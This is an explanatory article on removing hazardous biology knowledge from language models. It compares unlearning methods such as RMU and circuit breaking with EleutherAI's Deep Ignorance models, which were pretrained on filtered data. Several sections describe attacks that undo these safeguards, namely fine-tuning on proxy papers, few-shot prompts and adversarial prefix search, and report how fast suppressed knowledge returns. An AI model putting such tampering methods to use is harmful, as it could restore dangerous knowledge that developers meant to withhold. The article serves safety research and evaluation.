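# Language models pretrained without hazardous text as references for knowledge removal

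## Why a model trained without the hazardous text is a useful comparison

Developers train some language models on a corpus from which they have removed a particular kind of text, either because it bears on biological weapons or because it serves as a harmless stand-in for such material. Researchers study these models as a safeguard, since a model cannot reveal what it never learned. They also use them as a standard of comparison for unlearning, a family of techniques that try to remove knowledge from a model that has already acquired it.

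A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the developer runs the network through billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average prediction error, and lower is better. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of text chosen for a purpose such as making the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

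A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can screen users' requests and close their accounts. It loses both controls if it publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", and it cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can then fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which restores access to whatever knowledge the refusals blocked.

### What a recovered score can mean

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge that refusals keep a model from sharing. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that tricking a model out of its refusals gains an attacker little if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure that knowledge, and the biosecurity questions are called WMDP-Bio. The questions cover proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of dangerous information and that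 the question-writers judged safe to publish. CUT, an early form of the unlearning method RMU, lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, where random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 points. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, did only slightly better than chance at extracting the answers.

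RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) fine-tunes a model to move its activations on target text toward a fixed random vector of large norm. A second term in the training objective keeps its activations on ordinary text near their old values. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes circuit breaking, a method built on RMU that instead pushes the activations on harmful text until they are orthogonal to those of the original model. Circuit breaking has a similar term to protect ordinary text, and is meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it.

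Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on the kind of biology paper it was meant to forget, and the score climbs back to 65%. The papers may have taught the model the material from scratch, as they would teach any model that had never seen it. If so, the unlearning worked, and the attacker had to do all the training needed to teach the material. Or the material may have stayed in the weights, and a little training restored access to it. If so, the attacker started with a model that still held most of the knowledge.

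The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover hazardous knowledge does not show by itself whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no reliable baseline for comparison. Fifty steps, for example, is fast or slow only relative to the number of steps needed by a model that never learned the material.

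### Testing on facts the attacker does not have

Deeb and Roger avoided the need for the missing baseline by using a different test, which starts from a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let θ be the trained weights, and let U be the unlearning procedure. U has removed the answer if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, which means that the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different if the true answer had been the other year.

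To estimate this, they take a set of independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They unlearn all of them, then split them at random into a set T, which the attacker gets, and a set V, which is withheld. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Since T contains nothing about V, a high score on V must come from the weights.

Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B. For each collection of facts, the attacker fine-tuned the model on 628 facts (T) and tested it on 157 (V). The unlearning used plain sentences while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. Besides RMU, Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, which raises the loss on text to forget while lowering it on text to keep, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They tested each method at settings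 that reduced accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. On dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the attack restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Stronger unlearning did little better. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the material to keep to 25%, fine-tuning on T restored a high score on the event dates. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, the sort of model in which probes had found almost nothing.

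The results differed for a fourth collection, made up of randomly invented names and birth years that the model first had to learn by fine-tuning. The recovered share fell below 35% for gradient difference and wrong-answer training, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easy to reverse. If so, studies that insert facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them overstate how well unlearning works. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and an earlier version of it, which mistakenly contained duplicate names, gave the opposite result.

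Deeb and Roger made a small-scale version of this comparison with the birthday facts. As a control, they ran the attack on a model that had not been trained on any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%.

Deeb and Roger describe limits to their held-out design. It needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, so it can't test whether a skill such as programming is gone. A method that hid every fact in a different part of the network might also pass, because fine-tuning on T would not uncover V. A high score on V therefore shows that the model kept the information, but a low score is weaker evidence that the information is gone.

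### Retraining without the data

A model trained without the hazardous text provides a baseline for judging knowledge removal. Work on unlearning began with privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their records and the company must also remove the records' influence from the model it trained on them. The obvious way to do this is to retrain from scratch on everything else. *ERASER* (2023) makes the usual distinction between exact unlearning, which yields a model identical to the retrained one, and approximate unlearning, which gives up exactness for speed.

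Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, turned the retrained model into a formal standard. A network can hide the forgotten data in its output while its weights still hold information about them, so their definition covers anything an attacker could compute from the weights. Let f be any such computation, S the procedure that scrubs the weights w, and S₀ some procedure that does not depend on the deleted data. Scrubbing succeeds when

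KL( P(f(S(w)) | full data) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | data without the deleted part) ) = 0.

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose it is zero between the distributions of a function f's output on the scrubbed weights and on the weights of a model trained without the deleted data. An attacker who runs f on the weights then cannot tell, better than by chance, whether the deleted data were in the training set. Golatkar and colleagues compared their scrubbed image classifiers with networks trained from scratch without the data, and they call these networks the gold standard.

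Retraining is expensive even for modest models. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, which limits how far any one data point can influence training, so that deleting a point requires only partial retraining. It ran between 1.36 and 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch, depending on the dataset. The problem is much greater for large language models. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, also call the retrained model the gold standard, but consider it usually impractical because retraining costs too much and evaluators often have no access to the original corpus. Most evaluations of unlearned language models have therefore had no retrained model to compare them with. A few groups have since trained models for this comparison. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, never saw a large share of the biothreat text in their corpus.

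### Definitions

Let D be a pretraining corpus, F the part of D that contains the target knowledge, and A a training procedure with a fixed architecture and training budget.

- The unfiltered twin is A(D), the model trained on everything.
- The filtered model is A(D∖F), trained from scratch on the corpus without F.
- An unlearned model is U(A(D), F), where U alters the finished twin to suppress what it learned from F.

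A relearning test fine-tunes a model on target text and tracks its loss or score on other target text. Write L(M, n) for the target loss of model M after n tokens of such training. The recovery budget B(M) is the smallest n at which L(M, n) is no higher than L(A(D), 0), the loss of the untouched twin. The recovery ratio is

R(M) = B(M) / B(A(D∖F)),

so the filtered model has a ratio of 1 by construction. The idea predates large language models: a survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), describes the Anamnesis Index, computed from the number of passes through the deleted data that a model needs to get back within a set margin of its original accuracy. Values near 1 indicate effective unlearning, and values well below 1 suggest that information remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the token version given here.

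B(M) has to be the smallest budget over the available attacks, or it will partly reflect a poorly chosen attack. Deeb and Roger ran into this problem with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Glarou and Jaggi therefore give each model the learning rate and schedule that reach the threshold in the fewest tokens.

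### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers. A developer wants to remove a harmless subject, the history of lighthouses, from a model whose loss on lighthouse text is 2.00. The developer applies a different unlearning procedure to each of three copies of the model, producing models X, Y and Z. The developer also trains a filtered counterpart to the original model, without any lighthouse text, and then fine-tunes X, Y, Z and the filtered model on lighthouse text. The table gives each model's loss on unseen lighthouse text after each amount of fine-tuning, in thousands of tokens.

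| Model | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 2.60 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1 |
| X | 3.40 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 0.25 |
| Y | 3.10 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1 |
| Z | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 4 |

X needs only a quarter as many fine-tuning tokens as the filtered model to return to 2.00, because its weights still hold something the twin learned from F. Testing only before fine-tuning would make the unlearning look successful, because X starts out worse on lighthouses than the filtered model, which never read about them.

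Model Y regains the hazardous knowledge as quickly as the model trained without the hazardous text learns it. This is what would happen if the knowledge had really been removed. It might also happen if Y had kept some of the knowledge but become harder to train, and the two effects cancelled out.

Z takes four times as long to learn the subject as a model that knows nothing about it. Lack of knowledge can hardly explain the extra time, so a ratio above 1 between the two learning times measures an obstacle to learning and reveals little about how much knowledge the weights still hold. The obstacle may still be useful to an open-weight developer, and Glarou and Jaggi set out to create it.

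### Why one ratio is not enough

How Y compares with the filtered model depends on the loss threshold. To reach a loss of 2.35, the filtered model needs 25,000 tokens and Y needs 50,000, a ratio of 2. To reach 1.90, the filtered model needs 400,000 and Y needs 200,000, a ratio of 0.5. The twin's own loss is a natural threshold because it marks the level of performance that unlearning was meant to remove, but the full curve is more informative than a single threshold.

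The choice of fine-tuning text matters as much. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it either on other questions about some of those ten, or on questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the test. The second set brought back the forgotten names far more readily, although it did not mention the forgotten authors. At one level of unlearning by gradient ascent (training that increases the loss), the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while the questions worded like the test restored the names after only a few updates.

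If the fine-tuning text contains none of the target facts, a filtered model trained on it should never reach the threshold, so the ratio of training budgets has no finite denominator. The comparison then gives only a yes-or-no result, much like Deeb and Roger's test. Fine-tuning on the target text itself keeps the ratio meaningful and is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

Yoon and colleagues also criticized how BLUR compared fine-tuning sets. The sets differed in size, so one pass through each meant a different number of updates, and recovery rose and fell during fine-tuning. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded peak recovery, the apparent advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared.

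The choice of measure and dataset can reverse the result. *UNO* (2025) tests image generators with a fixed relearning budget instead of a fixed threshold. After 50 updates, it compares how far the forgotten class has returned in an unlearned model and in one retrained without that class. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. With language models, the choice between accuracy and loss could similarly change the result, because accuracy on four-choice questions can stay at 25% while the loss is already falling.

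### What the comparison takes for granted

The filtered model has to lack the hazardous knowledge, but it may lack it only partly. Golatkar and colleagues point out that one can always infer some properties of unseen data. For example, a person who has looked at many faces will expect the next one to have two eyes. A filtered model likewise learns whatever the rest of the corpus implies about F. If the filter also missed documents, the model starts with more of the knowledge, so its recovery budget shrinks and every ratio computed from it goes up. This makes removal in an unlearned model look more thorough than it is.

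The filtered model must also match its unfiltered counterpart in everything except the target knowledge. Filters tend to remove neighbouring material, and a filter for biothreat papers may remove much ordinary virology. The filtered model then needs more training to relearn the target because it has to learn the background too, which lowers the ratio of the unlearned model's relearning budget to the filtered model's. An unlearned model that kept only the harmless virology would seem to have kept the hazard. The two models can also differ in how long they were pretrained, unless the developer trains both for the same number of steps.

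The comparison also depends on chance. The definition of Golatkar and colleagues concerns the whole distribution of models that a training procedure could produce. A group that can afford to pretrain only one filtered model and one twin has a single sample from each distribution. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds takes little compute and shows how much the attack varies, but it doesn't show how much the baseline would have changed with a second pretraining run.

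## The Deep Ignorance models: how they were filtered and what they know

EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open language models, built a family of filtered models with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led the ten researchers, who published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, while the models in other open studies of filtering from around the same time had 2 billion or fewer.

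The team wanted to know whether filtering could safeguard open-weight models, and unlearning was a side interest. To isolate the filter's effect, they needed an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. A study of unlearning can use the same pair of models.

### A word list, then a classifier

The pretraining corpus held about 410 million documents, far too many to check with a large model. The team therefore built a first stage that clears most documents with little compute and a second stage that checks the rest more carefully.

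The first stage is a blocklist. Li and colleagues had published two sets of papers alongside WMDP-Bio, 24,453 that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien's team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms rarely found in ordinary text from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then remove terms unrelated to biological risk in a second pass. The team kept only terms for which proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of appearances in the labelled papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags documents that contain two or more of these terms and clears the rest, 91.58% of the pretraining corpus, without further review.

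On held-out labelled papers, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. That share fell to 44% when web pages were added to the test. Even 44% is higher than would be expected on the web, where proxy documents are much rarer than in the test sets. The team had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. By the counts in the paper, the model put about 8,500 of them, or 11%, in the proxy class, although the team had told it to include borderline cases.

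The second stage reviews the flagged documents with ModernBERT-Large, a small model that the team fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 examples. Most of the original labels belonged to scientific papers, but proxy knowledge might also appear in a lecture or an exam, so the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite each proxy paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also added the labelled web pages to the examples. The classifier estimates the probability that each passage of a document contains proxy knowledge, and the pipeline drops the document if any passage scores above 0.0105, or about 1%. The team chose this threshold because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, and they did little further tuning.

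The two stages together added 0.83% to the computation for a training run. About half of that went into rewriting papers to make training examples, which a developer would need to do only once for each subject.

### Pretraining, annealing and three strengths of filter

The models have the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, from an earlier EleutherAI series. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a corpus of English web pages, in a deduplicated version from the company Zyphra. The developers then annealed each model, raising the learning rate again and training it on 50 billion tokens of selected text. Half of these tokens came from web pages not used in the first phase, 23% from academic papers and 17% from Flan, a collection of instruction exercises that includes many multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the rest came from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

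The team put more science into this mixture than OLMo 2, a comparable project, had used, so that the unfiltered twin would learn enough proxy knowledge for the filters to have a visible effect. They trained only until the twin passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the remaining computing budget on filtered models. A run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs.

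| Filter | Method in pretraining | Documents removed | Method in annealing | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | Blocklist alone | 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | Blocklist, then classifier | 4.96% |
| Extra-weak | Blocklist, then classifier at threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | Blocklist, then classifier at threshold 0.5 | 2.02% |

The team also trained one model with both filtering stages in both pretraining and annealing, at the stricter threshold, and another with both stages in pretraining and only the blocklist in annealing. The released models' names can be misleading. In the paper, the weak filter uses only the blocklist during pretraining, but in the released names "weak filter" always means the two-stage version. The paper's weak-filter model is therefore called strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal, and e2e-weak-filter is a different model.

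At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed about one in nine of the pretraining documents that the blocklist had flagged. That matches the 11% from Llama's labels, but it is weak confirmation because the classifier was trained partly on those labels. Both figures suggest that most of the web text missing from the strong and weak models' training data had little to do with the target.

### What went out with the target text

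The team looked at random samples of what the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. Most of it came from academic papers and web pages. Some documents covered ordinary medicine, such as a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, a report on transplant rejection in mice and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Others had no connection with biology beyond a passing mention of the pandemic, such as a news story about oil prices and an article on a college basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020. The filter also removed a programmer's question about protecting compiled software and a set of French translation exercises. The team attributes the removal of the exercises partly to the classifier's English-only training data.

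O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They didn't measure accuracy on the real corpora, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

Losing some news about oil prices hardly changes a model that has read 500 billion tokens, but a filtered model that loses general virology and medicine is a worse reference, because it must then relearn that background too, which increases its recovery budget. Pretraining for the weak and strong models left out every document the blocklist flagged, so they have this problem in full. The extra-weak model keeps far more ordinary biology, but also some of the target knowledge.

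### Repairing the benchmark

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-choice questions, so random guessing should score about 25%. O'Brien et al. found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A filtered model could therefore score well above chance by using patterns in the answer choices, without knowing any biology.

To find the questions with such shortcuts, the team showed three larger open models the four choices without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed independently. The team dropped those 405 and kept the remaining 868 as the robust multiple-choice set. Memorization of test questions probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3's score, since Meta says its training data ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

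The repair is incomplete because the published percentages imply that the three models would still score 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the robust set with the question hidden. The real floor on this set for a capable test-taker is therefore somewhat above 25%.

The repair also removed some questions that measure knowledge. On the 405 dropped questions, the unfiltered twin scored 73%, the weak-filter model 57% and the strong-filter model 49%. If they tested only guessing skill, the three models should have scored about the same. A model trained on the literature can probably recognize the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

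The second repaired set uses cloze evaluation, in which the model never sees the choices together. For each answer a, made up of n tokens, the evaluator computes

s(a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest s. Dividing by n stops long answers from losing merely because they are long. The team used OpenAI's o3 to find the 197 questions that make sense only with the choices in view, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. This left 1,076 questions, and chance is again 25%.

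### Scores before any further training

The table compares the unfiltered twin with the five filtered models. PIQA tests common sense about everyday physical tasks, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the plausible continuation of a situation from several options. The extra-weak model's scores come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model card, and the others come from *Deep Ignorance*. All figures are percentages.

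| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| Two stages throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
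| Two stages, then blocklist alone | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 | 55.83 |

The filtered models are close to the unfiltered model in general ability. The strong-filter model scores 1.7 points lower on MMLU and the weak-filter model 0.1 points lower. On HellaSwag, every filtered model is within half a point of the unfiltered one. But on LAMBADA, the weak-filter model scores 7 points higher. This is poor evidence that filtering improves reading, because the unfiltered model's own score varies. It scored 47.08% in the paper's main results and 51.87% in a later experiment, before any extra training. Its score also fell from 63.03% to 47.08% during the annealing phase, so LAMBADA scores seem sensitive to the details of the last stage of training.

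In its blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI writes that the team was surprised by how little filtering reduced general ability, given that the blocklist removes nearly a tenth of the documents, and that filtering too little now looks like a more common danger than filtering too much. That conclusion holds for the four general benchmarks, which contain few questions on subjects close to the filtered one. The team also scored MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately from a set of 53 subjects that excludes those two as well as virology and medical genetics. They describe the effect on general ability as minor.

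On the cloze set, the four models with the stricter filters score between 24.4% and 26.8%. With 1,076 questions, a guesser's score would vary by about 1.3 points either way by chance, so none of the four differs clearly from guessing. The extra-weak model scores 29.4%, which is clearly above guessing, but its filter still took away about 60% of the twin's advantage over chance by removing less than 1% of the pretraining documents and 2% of the annealing documents. A filter that precise would be attractive for a reference model if it could also catch the remaining hazardous text.

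The unfiltered model acquired most of the knowledge that the cloze test detects from ordinary web text during pretraining. EleutherAI's figures for the released checkpoints put its cloze score at 36.06% at the end of pretraining and 36.34% after annealing, even though annealing added scientific papers. Its robust multiple-choice score rose more, from 38.25% to 42.97%, but that gain may come as much from the instruction exercises as from the papers.

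### The points above chance on multiple choice

The result is less clear on the robust set, where the filtered models with the stricter settings score between 34% and 37%. That is about 10 points above chance, too much to be luck on 868 questions. The weak filter removed only half of the twin's advantage over guessing. If the 10 points left after stricter filtering represent proxy knowledge, the reference has some of the knowledge it is meant to lack, and unlearned models compared with it would seem to have lost more knowledge than they have.

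Several findings suggest test-taking skill instead. With the question hidden, Llama 3.3 scored 33.5% on the same set, about what the filtered models score with the question shown. On cloze questions, where a model can't compare choices, the advantage disappears.

The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers so that their technical content was wrong, then trained strongly filtered models on them, hoping to fill the gaps in the models' knowledge with errors. This often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores instead. Since the false papers couldn't have taught the correct answers, the team suspects that they gave the models more general familiarity with biology and made them better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

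Some real knowledge may also remain. The filter missed about 2% of the labelled proxy papers, and nobody knows how much it missed in the web corpus. A model that has read plenty of school biology can also rule out absurd answers. Scores on the robust set don't distinguish these sources, so the cloze score is better evidence that the filtered models lack the target knowledge. But the twin reaches only 36.3% on the cloze test, so the whole range from ignorance to full knowledge is about 11 points, and sampling error covers a fair part of that. A relearning test that tracked loss would give a finer measurement.

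A reference model is useful even before anyone fine-tunes it, as the scores of the suppressed models show. The team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered twin, and in a second version added latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains against it. On the robust set, EleutherAI reports 29.49% for the first version and 27.42% for the second, both lower than the score of any model with filtering alone. Someone with only these scores might conclude that suppression had removed more knowledge than filtering.

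If a model scores below one that never learned the material, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Circuit breaking lowered the strong-filter model's robust score from 35.37% to 25.00%, although its cloze score had already been at chance. The method seems to disrupt whatever the model was using to choose among the answers. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 43.21% to 39.45% and its HellaSwag score from 55.90% to 48.03%. Fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking on the unfiltered twin, which a multiple-choice score taken beforehand could not have predicted.

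### Prompts that supply the missing facts

The team tried two ways of raising the scores through the prompt alone. The first put 16 solved questions before the test question. The filtered models then scored lower than the twin but higher than the circuit-broken models. The second used an automatic search for a string of characters that makes correct answers more likely when placed before a question. The filtered models resisted this attack better on average than the circuit-broken ones.

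The team also wrote a new test of how well the filtered models use information they are given. Claude 3.7 Sonnet composed 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers, and the team asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly as well as their unfiltered twin with it. In the blog post, EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may need both stored knowledge and the text in the prompt.

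This is a weakness in a safeguard, since an attacker can attach a search tool to the model, but it is mostly an advantage in a reference model. If the filtered model could no longer read a biology abstract, it would have lost much more than the target knowledge, and its comparison with an unlearned model would be harder to interpret.

### Practice on the test format

If a filter removed many multiple-choice exercises along with the biology, the filtered model would be worse at the format, and its low WMDP-Bio score would overstate its ignorance. The team tested this by training the finished twin and the finished weak-filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens, from MMLU's training questions. They first ran the blocklist over these documents so that the practice wouldn't teach proxy knowledge.

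| Model | Robust score before | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 |

The two models gained almost the same amount, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore doesn't explain the gap. The team thinks both models had already seen enough examples of the format during annealing, which included 28.6 million documents from Flan.

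The control gives weaker evidence about the 10 points above chance. Practice on unrelated questions slightly raised the filtered model's score, which fits the idea that part of that score is test-taking skill. But the 2-point change is only a little larger than the sampling error of one score, and the practice also changed the models in ways unrelated to the target. MMLU fell by 2.1 points in the twin and 3.2 in the filtered model, while LAMBADA rose by 9.7 and 7.6 points respectively. The team judged that format practice made too little difference to include in the main experiments.

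### Where the twins are not exactly matched

EleutherAI says the twin and the filtered models were trained identically except for the data, and argues that researchers can therefore attribute differences between them to filtering. The match is close, but the filtered models' data differ from the twin's by more than the removal of documents. Other limits apply to all of these models.

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering shortened the corpus, so the filtered models went through their data slightly more than once to reach that total, training twice on some documents that the unfiltered twin trained on once.

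In the weak-filter annealing data, the team replaced the documents it removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This keeps the share of scientific text about the same, so that the filtered model doesn't fall behind on science in general. Because the training data of the weak-filter model and its twin therefore differ by replaced text as well as deleted text, the weak-filter model only approximately fits the definition of a filtered model as one trained on D∖F.

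None of the models is instruction-tuned. They often repeat themselves and don't follow requests, so researchers can test them on structured benchmarks but can't hold a useful conversation with them. Unlearning methods are often tested on chat models, and results from an untuned base model may not apply to those.

The models are also weak for their size because their developers chose to stop training early. On all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered twin scores 52.79%, against 67.32% for OLMo 2 7B and 72.43% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the cloze set, the twin and Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, both score about 36%. Since the twin knows little, filtering had little knowledge to remove, and results from these models can't show how closely a filtered model would track a stronger twin trained for longer on more text.

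The release has one model for each combination of filters, so part of any difference between a filtered model and its counterpart may be due to chance in training.

### The released models

EleutherAI published 18 models. They share an architecture and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

| Group | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin, fully trained | No filter | 1 |
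| Filtered, fully trained | Strong, weak, two stages throughout, two stages then blocklist alone, extra-weak | 5 |
| Pretraining only, without annealing | Unfiltered, blocklist alone, two stages, extra-weak | 4 |
| Suppressed after training | Circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, on the twin, the weak-filter model and the strong-filter model | 6 |
| Trained on false documents | Strong filter with two levels of corruption | 2 |

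EleutherAI also provides intermediate checkpoints for the models trained with or without the filters, 101 from pretraining and 11 from annealing. Researchers can use them to track how the unfiltered twin and a filtered model diverge on proxy knowledge. The suppressed versions have no intermediate checkpoints because the team applied circuit breaking only to finished models. The *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, also includes an untrained copy of the network, both repaired question sets, the multiple-choice practice data and the original unfiltered mixtures for pretraining and annealing. The team withheld its filtered pretraining dataset as a precaution.

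With these files, a researcher can apply an unlearning method to the twin and run a relearning test against a model that never saw the removed documents, without pretraining a model. The team left most of that work to others and called the comparison of unlearning methods with filtering a promising direction. For such a test, the weak-filter model is the closest match to the twin on MMLU. The strong-filter model has the lowest cloze score, but sampling error could explain the difference between its score and the weak-filter model's.

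## The Deep Ignorance models against suppressed models under further training

Before any further training, circuit breaking looked at least as effective as filtering on the multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* then fine-tuned the filtered models, the matching unfiltered model and two circuit-broken copies of that unfiltered model on the subject the filters had removed.

### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

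The team trained each model on the proxy papers that Li and colleagues released with WMDP-Bio. The benchmark's questions were based on some of these papers, so the test favours the attacker. Each run went through the papers twice, in about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 on slightly older processors to pretrain one of the models. The team ran the test four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

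Earlier tests were much shorter. Deep Ignorance lists ten previous papers that fine-tuned models of at least a billion parameters to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. Four used at most 20 steps, Deeb and Roger used up to 1,570, and the longest run was 3,000.

Every model's score rose during the training, including the twin's. EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* says the circuit-broken model quickly returned to baseline levels after minor tampering. The filtered models remained noticeably worse than the baseline. The team puts the advantage of filtering over post-training safeguards at more than a factor of ten.

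If that factor applied to recovery budgets, circuit breaking would have a recovery ratio below 0.1, which would mean that the weights still held most of the knowledge. But the team plotted curves without calculating budgets from them. EleutherAI calls a filtered model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the baseline. The blog post doesn't specify whether the baseline is the twin's score before or after the same training, and a recovery budget uses the score before. Since the twin also improved, a filtered model could pass the twin's original score and still trail its new one. The result shows that the filtered models recovered far more slowly than the circuit-broken ones, but it doesn't establish that a filtered model needs more than 10,000 steps to reach the twin's original score.

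The curves also show the mean of the four runs, but a recovery budget should be based on the attack that needs the least training. If one kind of fine-tuning taught the filtered models faster than the other, the average makes them look slower to learn than they are. The same could be true of the circuit-broken models, so using the fastest attack on each could raise or lower the ratio.

EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes tampering harder, and expects that a filtered model would eventually learn the subject from enough good text. The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. It thinks the supply of good text is more likely to limit an attacker. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, which cover fairly harmless material, and text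 on real hazards may be harder to assemble. The team leaves open how the effort spent on such a collection relates to what a model learns from it. The difficulty of collecting text matters less for studies of unlearning, because the researcher already has the papers and can keep fine-tuning until the filtered model recovers.

The team ran the same test on the strong-filter models that had read false versions of the proxy papers. On multiple-choice questions, these models learned the real material slightly more slowly than a model with filtering alone. On the other tests, the false papers didn't help and sometimes made the model easier to attack. A clear slowdown would still have made these models worse references, because a model with wrong beliefs may have to overcome them before it learns the correct ones.

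### Whether slow relearning shows ignorance

In its blog post, EleutherAI invited others to look for conditions in which filtering resists tampering less well than its own tests suggest. In a 2026 preprint, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues report such a condition for the strong-filter model. They argue that the time a model takes to relearn depends on more than the information it contains.

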